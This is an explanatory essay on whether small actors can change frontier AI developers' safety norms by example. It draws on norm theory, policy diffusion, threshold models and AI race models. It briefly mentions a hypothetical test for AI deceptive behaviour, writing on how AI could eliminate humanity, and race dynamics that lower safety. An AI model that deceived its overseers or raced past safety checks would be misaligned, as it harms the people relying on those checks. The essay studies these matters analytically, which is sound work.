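# Can small actors change the norms of frontier AI developers by example?

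## Who counts as a small actor, and what it means to change a norm

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models currently available. Only a few companies can build them, and those companies decide many things the law leaves open, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, how much to publish about the results, and whether outside researchers may look for flaws without risking a lawsuit. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, explains that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time because private firms do most of the frontier research and deployment, the technology advances faster than regulation, and much of what AI affects lies outside direct state control.

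Many people who want to change how frontier AI developers behave work at universities, nonprofits, small AI labs and aid agencies, or in the governments of mid-sized countries. They cannot outspend a frontier developer, take away its customers or pass a law that binds it. They can still adopt a practice first, show what it costs and whether it works, and publish the method for others to use. The question is whether the large companies follow and, when they do, whether the example was the reason.

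### The dominant developers in late 2026

A dominant developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models and whose choices most others must take into account. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) how much computing capacity, or compute, five top developers were using at the end of 2025. Its median estimates, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The ranges around these estimates are wide (about 1 million to 2.5 million for DeepMind), so the order at the top is uncertain.

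Compute is an imperfect guide to who leads. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cautions that the five companies with the most compute do not necessarily have the best models, and estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The leader also changes. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), OpenAI led in the autumn of 2025, followed by Google and then, by spring, Anthropic. Chinese companies build strong models too, but the six leading ones earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. They are hardly small, but they have less influence on the field's practices than the five above.

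### Norms, small actors and influence by example

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind should behave, whether or not a law requires it. For example, passengers on a railway platform let others off the train before they board. No law requires this, but anyone who pushes in gets disapproving looks, and that disapproval makes the practice a norm. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm among states in nearly the same way, as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and holds that a quality of "oughtness" sets norms apart from other rules. Most frontier developers sell monthly subscriptions, but this is a habit rather than a norm, because nobody would think worse of a developer that stopped.

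Finnemore and Sikkink also point out that norms vary in strength, so a practice can be only partly expected, or expected by some AI developers and not by others. They add that the people who promote a norm always think it is good, as the defenders of slavery once did. So even proof that a small actor changed a norm would not show that the change was good.

A small actor is an organisation or state that cannot force a dominant developer to change through purchases, competition or law. An actor is small only in relation to the dominant developer, and that relation can change quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, by Epoch AI's figures, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest share offering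 ever, and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion.

Whether an actor counts as small therefore depends on its size when it acted. Even in 2023, Anthropic was only loosely "small". Few nonprofits will ever have $433 million, and unlike a university department, Anthropic competed for staff and customers with the companies it hoped to influence. Anything it achieved by example in those years is weak evidence about what a charity or an academic group could achieve.

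Demonstration means influencing others by doing something first, in public, so that they can see its drawbacks, its benefits and how to copy it. A household gives a demonstration when it fits a heat pump, shows the neighbours its winter bills and passes on the installer's number. Market power is the ability to change a company's conduct by granting or withholding sales, investment, supplies or access to a market. A supermarket uses market power over egg farmers when it stops stocking eggs from caged hens. In AI, cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle have some market power because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from such companies. Cibralic and colleagues add major purchasers, investors and insurers, who could write safety criteria into their contracts and checks, but hardly any of all these organisations are small actors.

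Demonstration differs from persuasion, public pressure, control of access and legal compulsion. Persuasion works by argument, so someone who explains why heat pumps are a good idea but heats their own home with gas is using only persuasion. Public pressure makes a practice damaging to a company's reputation, whether or not anyone has shown an alternative. Control of access is a form of market power, as when a conference refuses papers that lack a statement on data.

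Competition is the hardest of these to distinguish from demonstration, because it also leads to copying. In *Policy Diffusion*, Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017) give the usual account of how governments influence each other's policies. Governments learn from a policy's success or failure elsewhere, compete with each other for resources, or emulate what has come to seem appropriate. Demonstration works through learning and emulation. A developer that copies a practice because it is losing customers to competitors that have adopted it is responding to market power, even if the practice began in a university.

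Real cases mix demonstration, persuasion, pressure and market power. Suppose a nonprofit designs a test for deceptive behaviour and publishes the results of running it on a freely available model. Its staff then show the results to a developer's safety team and argue for the test. A newspaper lists the companies that have not used it, and a ministry asks about it before signing a contract. If the developer adopts the test a month later, all four were at work, and the nonprofit can honestly claim part of the result, though no one can say how large a part.

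### A test of influence

Scholars of environmental treaties have faced this problem too. In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, Betsill and Corell (2001) objected that most writers took the influence of non-governmental organisations for granted. They proposed that an NGO has influence when it intentionally gives negotiators information that changes what they do. They also asked researchers to combine several types of data, sources and methods to control for over-determination, where more than one cause would have been enough to produce the outcome. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, in work on green groups and climate agreements, note that studies have often confused influence with access, activities or resources. For example, a group can get meetings at a company's headquarters and publish many reports without changing what the company does.

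The same approach suits influence by example, with one change. Intention drops out, because a company can copy a lab that never meant to persuade anyone. Five questions remain:

1. Did the small actor do it first?
2. Did dominant developers then adopt it in recognisable form?
3. Do they, or their documents, credit the source?
4. Would competition, scandal, a government request or law have produced the change anyway?
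5. Did conduct change, and did the change last?

"Recognisable form" has to mean more than a shared general idea, because many people could independently conclude that a company should test a model before selling it. Coincidence is a poor explanation when a developer's document shares an earlier one's headings, unusual terms or arbitrary cut-off points.

Researchers have some evidence about credit. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that norms prompt actors to justify what they do, which leaves a record of communication that others can study. Their example is the United States, which in the 1990s explained at length why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea. It would have had no need to do so without an emerging norm against landmines. Similarly, a developer that apologises for publishing its safety results late shows that it thinks somebody expects them. But companies have reasons to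 hide a rival's influence on them, and reasons to thank a nonprofit whose goodwill they want. An acknowledgement is the strongest evidence when it is specific, early and inconvenient to the person making it, while the absence of one proves little.

Deciding whether an example changed a norm depends, in most cases, on whether the change would have happened anyway, which nobody can test by experiment. The best available evidence is usually a comparison between developers. If a company saw the example and adopted the practice without facing a scandal, an official request or a new law, those rival explanations are much weaker. The example may have shaped the practice without causing its adoption if every company adopted it within two weeks of a government request.

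The last question, about conduct, requires a distinction between adoption in form and in substance. A developer adopts a practice in form when it publishes the document or makes the pledge. It adopts the practice in substance when it changes its conduct, for example by running tests it would otherwise have skipped, delaying a release or fixing a flaw. Either can happen without the other, since a company may publish a policy that its engineers never consult, or use an outsider's test without telling anyone. Finnemore and Sikkink likewise measure the existence and strength of a norm separately from changes in behaviour, so that they can ask whether one affects the other. In the landmine example, the norm was strong enough to require excuses even though the mines stayed in the ground.

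Outsiders can see form far more easily than substance, because documents are public and dated, while companies decide in private meetings whether to hold back a model. A survey of the public record will therefore tend to overstate the effect of copied documents and miss changes that left no document. Whether a change lasts is a separate question, because a promise that was easy to keep when a company made it may become hard to keep once a rival pulls ahead.

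### Why being first proves little

If a small lab publishes a practice in March and the large companies have adopted it by December, the dates alone are weak evidence that the lab influenced them. Suppose twenty small labs and five dominant developers will all eventually adopt a practice, each for its own reasons and in random order. Even with no influence, the chance that a small lab comes first is 20 in 25, or 80%, because there are more small labs.

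Policy researchers have found the same weakness in their own evidence. Braun and Gilardi (2006) note that governments can adopt the same law one after another through fully independent decisions, which can be mistaken for imitation. They reserve the word "diffusion" for choices that depend on one another. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) model governments that choose among policies over two periods, knowing each policy's ideological position but not, at first, how well it works. In one version of the model, governments learn only from their own experience, while in the other they also learn from one another's experiments. The two versions give such similar results that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments that learned nothing from their neighbours. Volden and colleagues suggest using the remaining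 differences to design better tests.

AI developers fit the first version closely. They build similar products, sell them to similar customers and run into similar trouble within months of one another. If five companies each suffer an embarrassing failure, each may decide independently to test more carefully. Their new policies would then appear one after another, even though the first had no influence on the rest. Dates can rule out a policy's influence on earlier ones, but establishing its influence on later ones requires the other kinds of evidence.

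### The missing failures

Well-known cases are also misleading because people chose them for their success. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, argues that scholars gave so much prominence to norm entrepreneurs, the people who set out to establish new norms, that their field became "marred by case selection bias". Bloomfield proposes giving equal attention to "antipreneurs", who defend the status quo. Charli Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* also addresses this gap by analysing why global advocacy networks neglect certain issues altogether, according to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book. Such research is laborious because failures leave so little evidence. Nobody writes the history of a template that no company ever used. If a hundred groups publish a practice and developers copy five, a reader of case studies sees only those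 five and may conclude that the method usually works.

The best measure of how far this can distort a body of evidence comes from foreign aid. Between 2016 and 2020 the Dutch government spent €1.2 billion on helping civil society groups lobby governments, companies and community leaders, mostly in poorer countries. *What Can We Learn From Qualitative Impact Evaluations* (Sharma Waddington, Umezawa and White, 2025) assesses how far readers can trust the causal claims in 36 evaluations of these programmes. In the larger group of programmes, 89% of the reported outcomes were positive, as were 80% in a smaller group on sexual and reproductive health. These rates are surprisingly high for lobbying, which the review compares to venture capital, where most investments fail and a few pay for the rest.

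The causal evidence behind the outcomes was thin. The evaluations left the programme's contribution unclear for 69% of outcomes in the larger group and 82% in the smaller. More than half of the evaluations gave no clear timeline showing that the work came before the change, and very few tried to rule out other causes. Interviewers often began by asking about the programme, which encourages people to credit it. Sharma Waddington and colleagues placed high confidence in the findings of two evaluations, medium confidence in 19 and low confidence in 15. They acknowledge that some of the low scores reflect poor reporting more than poor research, and that many of the evaluations had purposes besides proving cause and effect. Still, the evaluators were paid and had access to staff, documents and beneficiaries. Most claims that a small actor changed an AI company's conduct rest on weaker evidence,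 often the small actor's own word.

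## What research on international norms says about influence without power

No world government can force states to change their conduct, yet most states have given up practices that once suited them, such as treating captured army medics as spoils of war or denying women the vote. Political scientists have studied these changes for decades, and in several of their cases the change began with people who had no power over the governments concerned. Their theories are the closest available account of how a small actor might change how an AI company behaves.

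### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments, mostly out of empathy, altruism or belief in the idea itself. One such entrepreneur was Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning wars. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from and, usually, some governments willing to take up the cause.

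A cascade begins when enough states have adopted the norm that others follow quickly, even without domestic demand. Early adopters and campaigners praise the states that join and criticise those that hold out, sometimes adding sanctions or rewards. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore find "contagion", the word some writers use for this process, too passive. Governments give in to the pressure because they want to look legitimate at home and abroad, and because their leaders want to belong and be well thought of. By the internalisation stage, people follow the norm without discussing it. Professional training is a major reason for this, since it teaches doctors and soldiers their profession's values along with its techniques.

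The tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade rarely comes before a third of all countries have adopted it. American campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls in 1848, but it took until 1930 for twenty countries, about a third of the total, to give women the vote. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Support for the landmine ban grew from sixty countries, again about a third, to 124 between May and December 1997.

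The one-third threshold is a rule of thumb at best. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will, and they take the figure from norms that did tip. Also, not all forty-eight latecomers to women's suffrage adopted it freely. Japan, for instance, gave women the vote in 1945 under American occupation.

New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote ten to twenty years before Britain and the United States. But until 1930 no country followed without strong pressure from suffrage groups at home, even though New Zealand had visibly come to no harm. Britain and the United States had also changed their laws by the time the cascade of adoptions began, so we cannot tell from this history whether the small pioneers would have set it off alone.

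If AI developers behave in the same way, a small lab's example will achieve little until somebody inside a frontier developer, most likely one of its own researchers, wants the practice. Finnemore and Sikkink describe domestic campaigners who used foreign norms to strengthen a minority position at home, and a safety team could use an outside example similarly.

Some norms also spread more easily than others, and Finnemore and Sikkink collect several hypotheses about why, which they offer for testing rather than as findings. Clear and specific norms should spread more easily than vague ones, and so should norms against bodily harm to innocent people, especially where the chain from cause to harm is short. This might explain why the campaigns against slavery and for suffrage succeeded while a temperance campaign, with many of the same organisers, never reached a tipping point. A new norm should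 also spread more easily when campaigners attach it to an old one. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little headway until they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women. States that are insecure about their standing may be the most eager adopters. By these criteria, a small actor would do best with a precise practice that prevents an obvious harm, offered to a developer that worries about its reputation. Many AI safety practices fit these criteria badly, because the harm they address is hypothetical or many steps removed from the model.

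### When every adopter is critical

Which states adopt a norm matters as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's purpose suffers without that state's support. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. France and Britain made landmines, and their support for the ban in mid-1997 may have helped start the cascade.

A third of five dominant developers is two companies, so we learn almost nothing by counting adopters. It matters more whether the norm can achieve its purpose if one of the five refuses, and this depends on the practice. A developer that publishes the known limits of its models helps its own users, whatever the others do. But if the aim is to keep instructions for making a biological weapon out of reach, a single developer that ignores the norm can undo the restraint of the other four. All five are then critical,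 and no number of small adopters can make up for a missing one. A university that could not have built a dangerous model gives up nothing by promising never to release one.

A norm can cascade without the support of every critical state. The United States refused to sign the landmine treaty, and the norm spread anyway. States can also be critical because of their moral stature. South Africa had that stature under Nelson Mandela, and his decision to support the treaty influenced other African states in particular. A small actor that AI researchers respect highly might have some of the same effect, though only on developers that care what those researchers think.

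### Four routes from one government to another

Research on policy diffusion tries to identify the channel through which one government's choice affects another's. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) asked why privatisation, open capital markets and democracy spread so far in the 1980s and 1990s, when the share of countries that were democratic rose from under 30% to almost 60%. They considered competition, learning and emulation, along with coercion, in which a stronger party attaches rewards or penalties to a policy.

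Coercion and competition change what a government stands to gain or lose from a policy, while learning changes what it believes about the policy's effects. In emulation, a government copies countries it admires or resembles, or follows expert advice, without being able to tell whether the policy will benefit it.

Simmons and colleagues propose a different test for each route. The last column of the table applies their tests to AI developers.

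| Route | What to look for among governments | Equivalent among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Adopters depend on a body that wants the policy, such as the International Monetary Fund | The developer depends on a supplier, investor or ministry that asks for the practice |
| Competition | Adoption follows adoption by direct rivals for trade or investment | Adoption follows adoption by a rival for the same customers |
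| Learning | Adoption becomes likelier after the policy succeeds elsewhere | Adoption follows published results showing that the practice works |
| Emulation | Adoption follows peers or expert networks, after allowing for the other three routes | Adoption follows peers or professional opinion, with little interest in results |

Demonstration relies on learning and emulation, but it can also set off competition indirectly. Simmons and colleagues expect competitive copying to run between equals, "among the Davids and among the Goliaths", so a dominant developer has no commercial reason to match a nonprofit but may have one to match another dominant developer. A small actor that wins over one large company might therefore reach the others through competition, provided that the practice affects sales or investment fairly soon, which is unlikely if customers don't notice it.

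Learning is the route best suited to a small actor with good evidence, but its main weakness is that a developer may doubt the evidence applies to its own models. Simmons and colleagues describe ideal learning as Bayesian updating, in which people revise the probability of a belief with each new piece of evidence. Suppose a developer sees a 30% chance that a new safety test is worthwhile, and a small lab then reports success with it. If the developer thinks such a report has an 80% chance of appearing when the test is worthwhile and a 40% chance when it is not, its estimate should rise to 46%. A second, independent success would raise it to 63%. But if the developer thinks results on small models reveal little about its own, it might put the two chances at 60% and 50%, and the first success would raise its estimate only to 34%. The small lab can address this doubt better by running the test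 on a larger model, closer to the developer's own, than by repeating it on small ones.

Real governments are less systematic, and notice striking successes or whatever their contacts happen to tell them about. In the same set of studies, Chang Kil Lee and David Strang examined cuts in public employment among the rich countries of the OECD. Governments responded strongly to evidence that cuts had improved economic performance and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. The prevailing economic theory shaped which evidence they accepted. A company's managers may likewise discount a demonstration that contradicts what they already believe.

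Emulation also has drawbacks for small actors, because the models are often powerful countries. Finnemore and Sikkink likewise expect norms to spread from states that others regard as successful. Experts are a partial exception, since professional networks can influence governments by argument alone. But Simmons and colleagues point out that Latin American governments may have sent economists to study in Chicago because those governments already favoured free markets. Similarly, a developer that hires a nonprofit's safety researchers may already have agreed with them.

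Actors that emulate others also tend to adopt norms on paper without putting them into practice. In an earlier study, Strang and Patricia Chang found that many countries ratified treaties on welfare rights, but that ratification raised welfare spending only in developed ones. Simmons and colleagues attribute this less to bad faith than to the strength of the norm, which led countries to accept duties they could not afford. An AI company with a small safety team could likewise publish a policy it lacks the means to carry out.

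In these studies, which route matters most depends on the policy. Competition best explained the spread of investment treaties and corporate tax reform. For democracy, the support campaigners received from democratic groups in neighbouring countries mattered most. So the importance of competition in one area of AI, such as pricing, is a poor guide to its importance in another, such as safety testing.

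### Why organisations copy each other

Sociologists had asked a similar question about organisations. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) argues that once a set of organisations forms a recognisable field, its members grow more alike even as they try to change. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share training and carry its standards from job to job.

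Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, recounts one of the cases behind the theory. WNET, a public television station in New York, faced large cuts in its government funding under the Reagan administration and wanted to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. It had many small, autonomous departments, and consultants recommended a more top-down structure that would make it seem modern. The station ended up looking like any other broadcaster. The consultants had no authority over WNET, but they influenced it by offering a ready-made model when it was short of money and unsure of itself.

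It is less clear whether the theory applies to AI developers. In a lecture also called *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) limited the three pressures to fields where competition is not fierce. Where organisations' survival depends on their performance, competition alone makes them alike. Frontier AI is highly competitive, but the companies compete on their models' capabilities and prices. It is hard to tell whether a safety practice has prevented a disaster, and Powell says mimetic copying depends on success being ambiguous. The theory is therefore more likely to hold for safety practices than for the models themselves.

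Normative pressure may be the most useful of the three to small actors. Universities train the researchers whom developers hire, and people sometimes move from a nonprofit or a small lab to a large company. A new employee who has run a test before can show colleagues how it works and how long it takes. An outsider who relies on published documents would probably miss this kind of demonstration.

### Recruiting stronger allies and adapting norms

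Small actors can also use the power of allies. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink describe a "boomerang" pattern, in which groups that cannot move their own government look for allies abroad, who then put pressure on that government. Human rights groups under a dictatorship, for example, might supply information that persuades a foreign parliament to make aid conditional on the release of prisoners.

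Researchers whom an AI developer ignores could still influence it through a large customer or an insurer. If the customer then makes a safety test a condition of its contract, the developer is responding to market power, but the researchers' demonstration may have convinced the customer that the test was practical. Judging the researchers' influence would require asking the customer as well as the developer, and finding out whether the customer would have demanded the test anyway.

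Amitav Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004) focuses on those who receive a norm. Acharya argues that local actors adapt foreign ideas to fit their existing beliefs, and accept the ideas that can be adapted this way. Southeast Asian governments adopted a European idea of security through regular dialogue after adapting it to their own habits of informality and non-interference. They resisted proposals that would have let them intervene in each other's affairs.

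This suggests that a small actor should design a practice that a company can alter without destroying its purpose. It also makes influence harder to detect, because the better a developer fits a borrowed practice to its own ways of working, the less the result resembles the original. If the company's version shares no headings or odd cut-off points with the original, that may mean only that the company adapted the practice thoroughly.

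### The Brussels effect

The leading account of influence through market size leaves little room for example. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argues that the European Union sets standards for much of the world's commerce without needing other countries to agree. Companies that want to sell in Europe must follow European rules there, and many find it simplest to follow them everywhere. A shorter version of the argument, *Exporting Standards* (2014), sets out five conditions:

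1. The jurisdiction has a large market that foreign companies cannot afford to leave.
2. It has the expertise to write rules and the power to punish those who break them.
3. It prefers strict rules, since a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the rest.
4. It regulates things that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can flee a high tax.
5. Companies find it impossible, or too expensive, to keep different standards for different markets.

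The car industry shows how much depends on the first condition. European rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold virtually no cars in the EU, but Korean and Japanese manufacturers with a strong presence there adapted. The main difference was how much business they stood to lose, as one would expect if market power influenced their decisions.

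Exporters that have paid to meet the European standard often lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic competitors. Bradford calls this the "de jure" Brussels effect, as opposed to the "de facto" effect on companies' conduct. Neither effect requires anyone to believe that the rule is right. Companies would often prefer a different rule but comply because leaving the market would cost more.

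For this reason, a company that follows a practice worldwide has not necessarily accepted a norm. It may only be avoiding the expense of two versions. AI developers have this incentive only for some practices. Training a large model is so expensive that they do it once, and they can hardly follow one set of rules for Europe and another for Asia when they do. But they can easily delay a release or switch off a feature in a single country, so a rule about features may never spread beyond where it was adopted.

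Small actors lack the large market that the Brussels effect requires. Even a middle power with expert regulators and a preference for strict rules may find that a developer would rather leave than comply. Still, Bradford does not present market size as the only way to spread a standard. Regulators in a large market could take the content of a rule from a small actor's working example, as with the EU's rules for AI, and the size of the market would give developers a reason to comply.

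### Contested norms, forgotten norms and companies

All these theories have difficulty accounting for norms that fail to spread. Bloomfield's complaint that scholars chose to study successful norms applies to the norm life cycle, even though Finnemore and Sikkink say plainly that many norms never reach a tipping point. Research on organisations also tends to focus on convergence. In *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, Beckert (2010) notes that DiMaggio and Powell never meant to claim that convergence matters more than divergence, but homogenisation still became the emphasis. In his lecture, Powell lists practices that never become standard and professional groups that pull an organisation in different directions among the open problems.

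Another criticism is that the life cycle treats a norm as something fixed that actors accept or refuse, when in practice they keep arguing about what it means. In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann separate disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid. They argue that disputes over application can strengthen a norm, whereas widespread rejection of its validity is likely to weaken it. An AI developer that asks whether a minor update needs a full round of safety tests is disputing application, and in doing so accepts that major releases need them. A developer that calls such tests pointless is disputing the norm's validity.

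Norms can also disappear. Gentlemen in the American South, for example, once had to fight duels to defend their honour. Because the life cycle ends with internalisation, it is easy to forget that practices people once took for granted have disappeared. Powell admits a similar gap in research on organisations, which needs a theory of how practices fall out of use to match its theory of how they spread. The gap matters for AI because developers adopted many of their safety practices only a few years ago, and these have had little time to become habits.

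Finally, AI developers differ from states. A norm cascade among nearly two hundred governments is a statistical pattern, but among five companies it may consist of three decisions by people who know each other. Governments care about legitimacy partly because it helps them stay in power, whereas companies answer to investors and can lose their position within months. Norms among states have also spread slowly. Women's suffrage took about eighty years to reach its tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suspect that norms now spread faster, and cite the norm against violence against women. It went from emergence to cascade in under twenty years, though even that would span many generations of AI models.

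The theory may suit companies better than states in one respect. Finnemore and Sikkink base their claims about esteem and conformity on research into individuals, and admit that it is hard to generalise from a person to a state. It is easier to generalise to a company where a founder or a few executives make the main decisions. Finnemore and Sikkink also mention that environmental campaigners have pressured companies directly, as in the campaign against McDonald's plastic sandwich boxes. Five companies are too few for the statistical tests that diffusion researchers run on governments, but with so few, a researcher could trace each decision through documents and interviews.

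## When a developer gains by copying a practice, and when competition stops it

Each dominant developer decides for itself whether to copy a practice, so it helps to ask what a single company gains and loses by doing so. As a simple rule, a developer adopts a practice when

*benefit + gain in reputation > believed cost + ground lost to rivals that do not adopt*

The benefit is whatever the practice does for the developer, such as catching a fault before customers do. Reputation is the developer's standing with customers, staff and officials. The cost includes staff time and computing power. The ground lost is the sales, investment and staff that go to rivals that moved faster by skipping the practice.

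A small lab's demonstration can correct a developer's beliefs about the benefits and drawbacks of copying a practice, but a rival can still release its model first.

A developer can also gain ground by copying a practice. If customers prefer developers that follow it, the holdouts lose business and competition spreads the practice instead of blocking it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can all change which choices benefit a developer.

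### A cheap document and a costly delay

The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. In one case, a developer considers publishing a document about its model's known weaknesses. In the other, it considers holding back a new model for three months of testing. A small lab then tries each practice and publishes the costs and results.

| | Document, before the demonstration | Document, after | Delay, before the demonstration | Delay, after |
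|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 200 | 300 |
| Gain in reputation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50 | 50 |
| Believed cost | 2.0 | 0.3 | 150 | 20 |
| Ground lost to rivals | 0.1 | 0.1 | 600 | 600 |
| Net gain | −1.0 | +0.7 | −500 | −270 |

The developer had thought the document would tie up a large team, but the small lab showed that two people could write it in a few weeks. Correcting that estimate is enough to make the developer publish even if nobody outside noticed, because the benefit of 0.5 is now greater than the effort of writing it and the ground lost to competitors combined.

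The small lab's more impressive results on testing lower the developer's estimate of the cost from 150 to 20 and raise the benefit by half. The developer still loses 270 by waiting, and its decision would be the same even if the tests were free.

The demonstration still helps if some rivals are willing to wait too. Suppose the lost ground shrinks in proportion to the share of the competition that also delays. Before the demonstration, the developer would wait only if more than about 83% of the competition did the same. Afterwards, it would wait if a little over 45% did. So a good demonstration can make an agreement among developers easier to reach, but cannot replace one. A promise to wait regardless of what rivals do is hard to keep, and Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause.

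Adopting a written code can also put a developer at a disadvantage. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight principles for safety research, including independent checks on claims, and treats their adoption as a coordination problem in which the first mover is at a disadvantage. A lab that reports its model's failures in full may look worse than one that found just as many and didn't report them. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. The sample is very small, but the result is consistent with a practice that is widely recommended but that nobody wants to adopt first.

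### Thresholds, and whether an outsider counts

How much a developer falls behind by adopting a practice depends on how many rivals have adopted it, so each developer's decision depends on the others'. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models such choices. It defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where perceived benefits begin to exceed perceived costs.

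Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window unprompted, another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one person has started, the next has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person sets off the second, those two set off the third, and so on until everybody riots. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person breaks a window and nobody joins in. Newspapers would describe a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

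The same thing can happen with six imaginary developers. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, all six adopt the practice, one after another. If the second developer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first developer ever adopts it, although the average threshold has risen just from 2.5 to 2.7. Macy and Evtushenko, who later revised the model, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest in acting to how that interest is distributed.

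Suppose a university group has already adopted the practice, and the developers count it as a peer. In the second case, the first developer's adoption brings the total to two, which is enough for both developers with a threshold of 2. That makes four adopters, and the remaining developers follow. If the developers count the group as only half a peer, the total is one and a half, and no other developer adopts the practice.

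An outsider can have a large effect even when the thresholds are picked at random. If each of the six thresholds is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5, all six developers adopt in 36% of cases. Adding one outside adopter that they count as a peer raises this to 79%. Real thresholds are not random, so these percentages only illustrate how much can depend on whether developers count the outsider as a peer.

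Granovetter allowed for unequal influence by counting friends more than strangers. A person with a threshold of 50% joins a riot once half the crowd is rioting. If 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting and all are strangers, this person stays out. But if the crowd includes 20 friends who count double, and 15 of the 48 rioters are friends, the perceived share of rioters is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. A respected research group might likewise have more influence than its size suggests.

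Whether a developer counts an outsider's adoption of a practice probably depends on why the developer is waiting to adopt it. A university's adoption matters if the developer wants evidence that the practice is workable or that people in the field now expect it, but not if the developer is waiting for rivals to stop taking its customers. An outsider could therefore start a cascade for the document in the table, but could hardly start one for the delay.

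Under this model, adoption is also a poor guide to what developers think. All six may adopt even though only one wanted the practice for its own sake, or five may hold back even though most would happily have adopted after two others. Full adoption was also fragile in Granovetter's simulations of riots. When friendships gave some people more influence than others, the most common outcome for the crowd in which everyone had rioted was a single rioter. The crowd that had produced only one rioter changed little, and rarely had more than five or ten.

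### How large a minority has to be

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a committed minority can overturn an established convention. The researchers put 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs within a group saw a picture of a face, and each person entered a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group quickly settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who pushed a different one.

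In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, most of the others switched to it. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

There are several reasons to doubt that two committed developers out of six could bring round the other four, even though two is more than a quarter of the group. The players were paid only for matching, whichever name they used, so a player who expected the new name lost nothing by switching. A developer that delays a model can lose money if even one rival doesn't, even when the others do. The players also met at random and did not know how large their group was, whereas developers know who their rivals are and can wait for a particular one to act. Finally,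 the confederates were players themselves and met the others as equals, while a nonprofit is outside the group of developers and does not meet them as an equal.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% figure is not universal. Their experiment is a better guide to practices that developers value mainly because others use them, such as a common format for reporting test results, than to practices that put the first adopter at a disadvantage.

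### Models of an AI race

A separate line of research, going back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), studies those disadvantages. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, if they don't mind who wins, to 1, if they consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

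If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers the risk to 60%.

More surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when the two teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader cuts its precautions when it sees a rival close behind. A small actor that publishes how closely matched the leading models are might therefore do harm, though the result concerns information about capabilities rather than safety methods.

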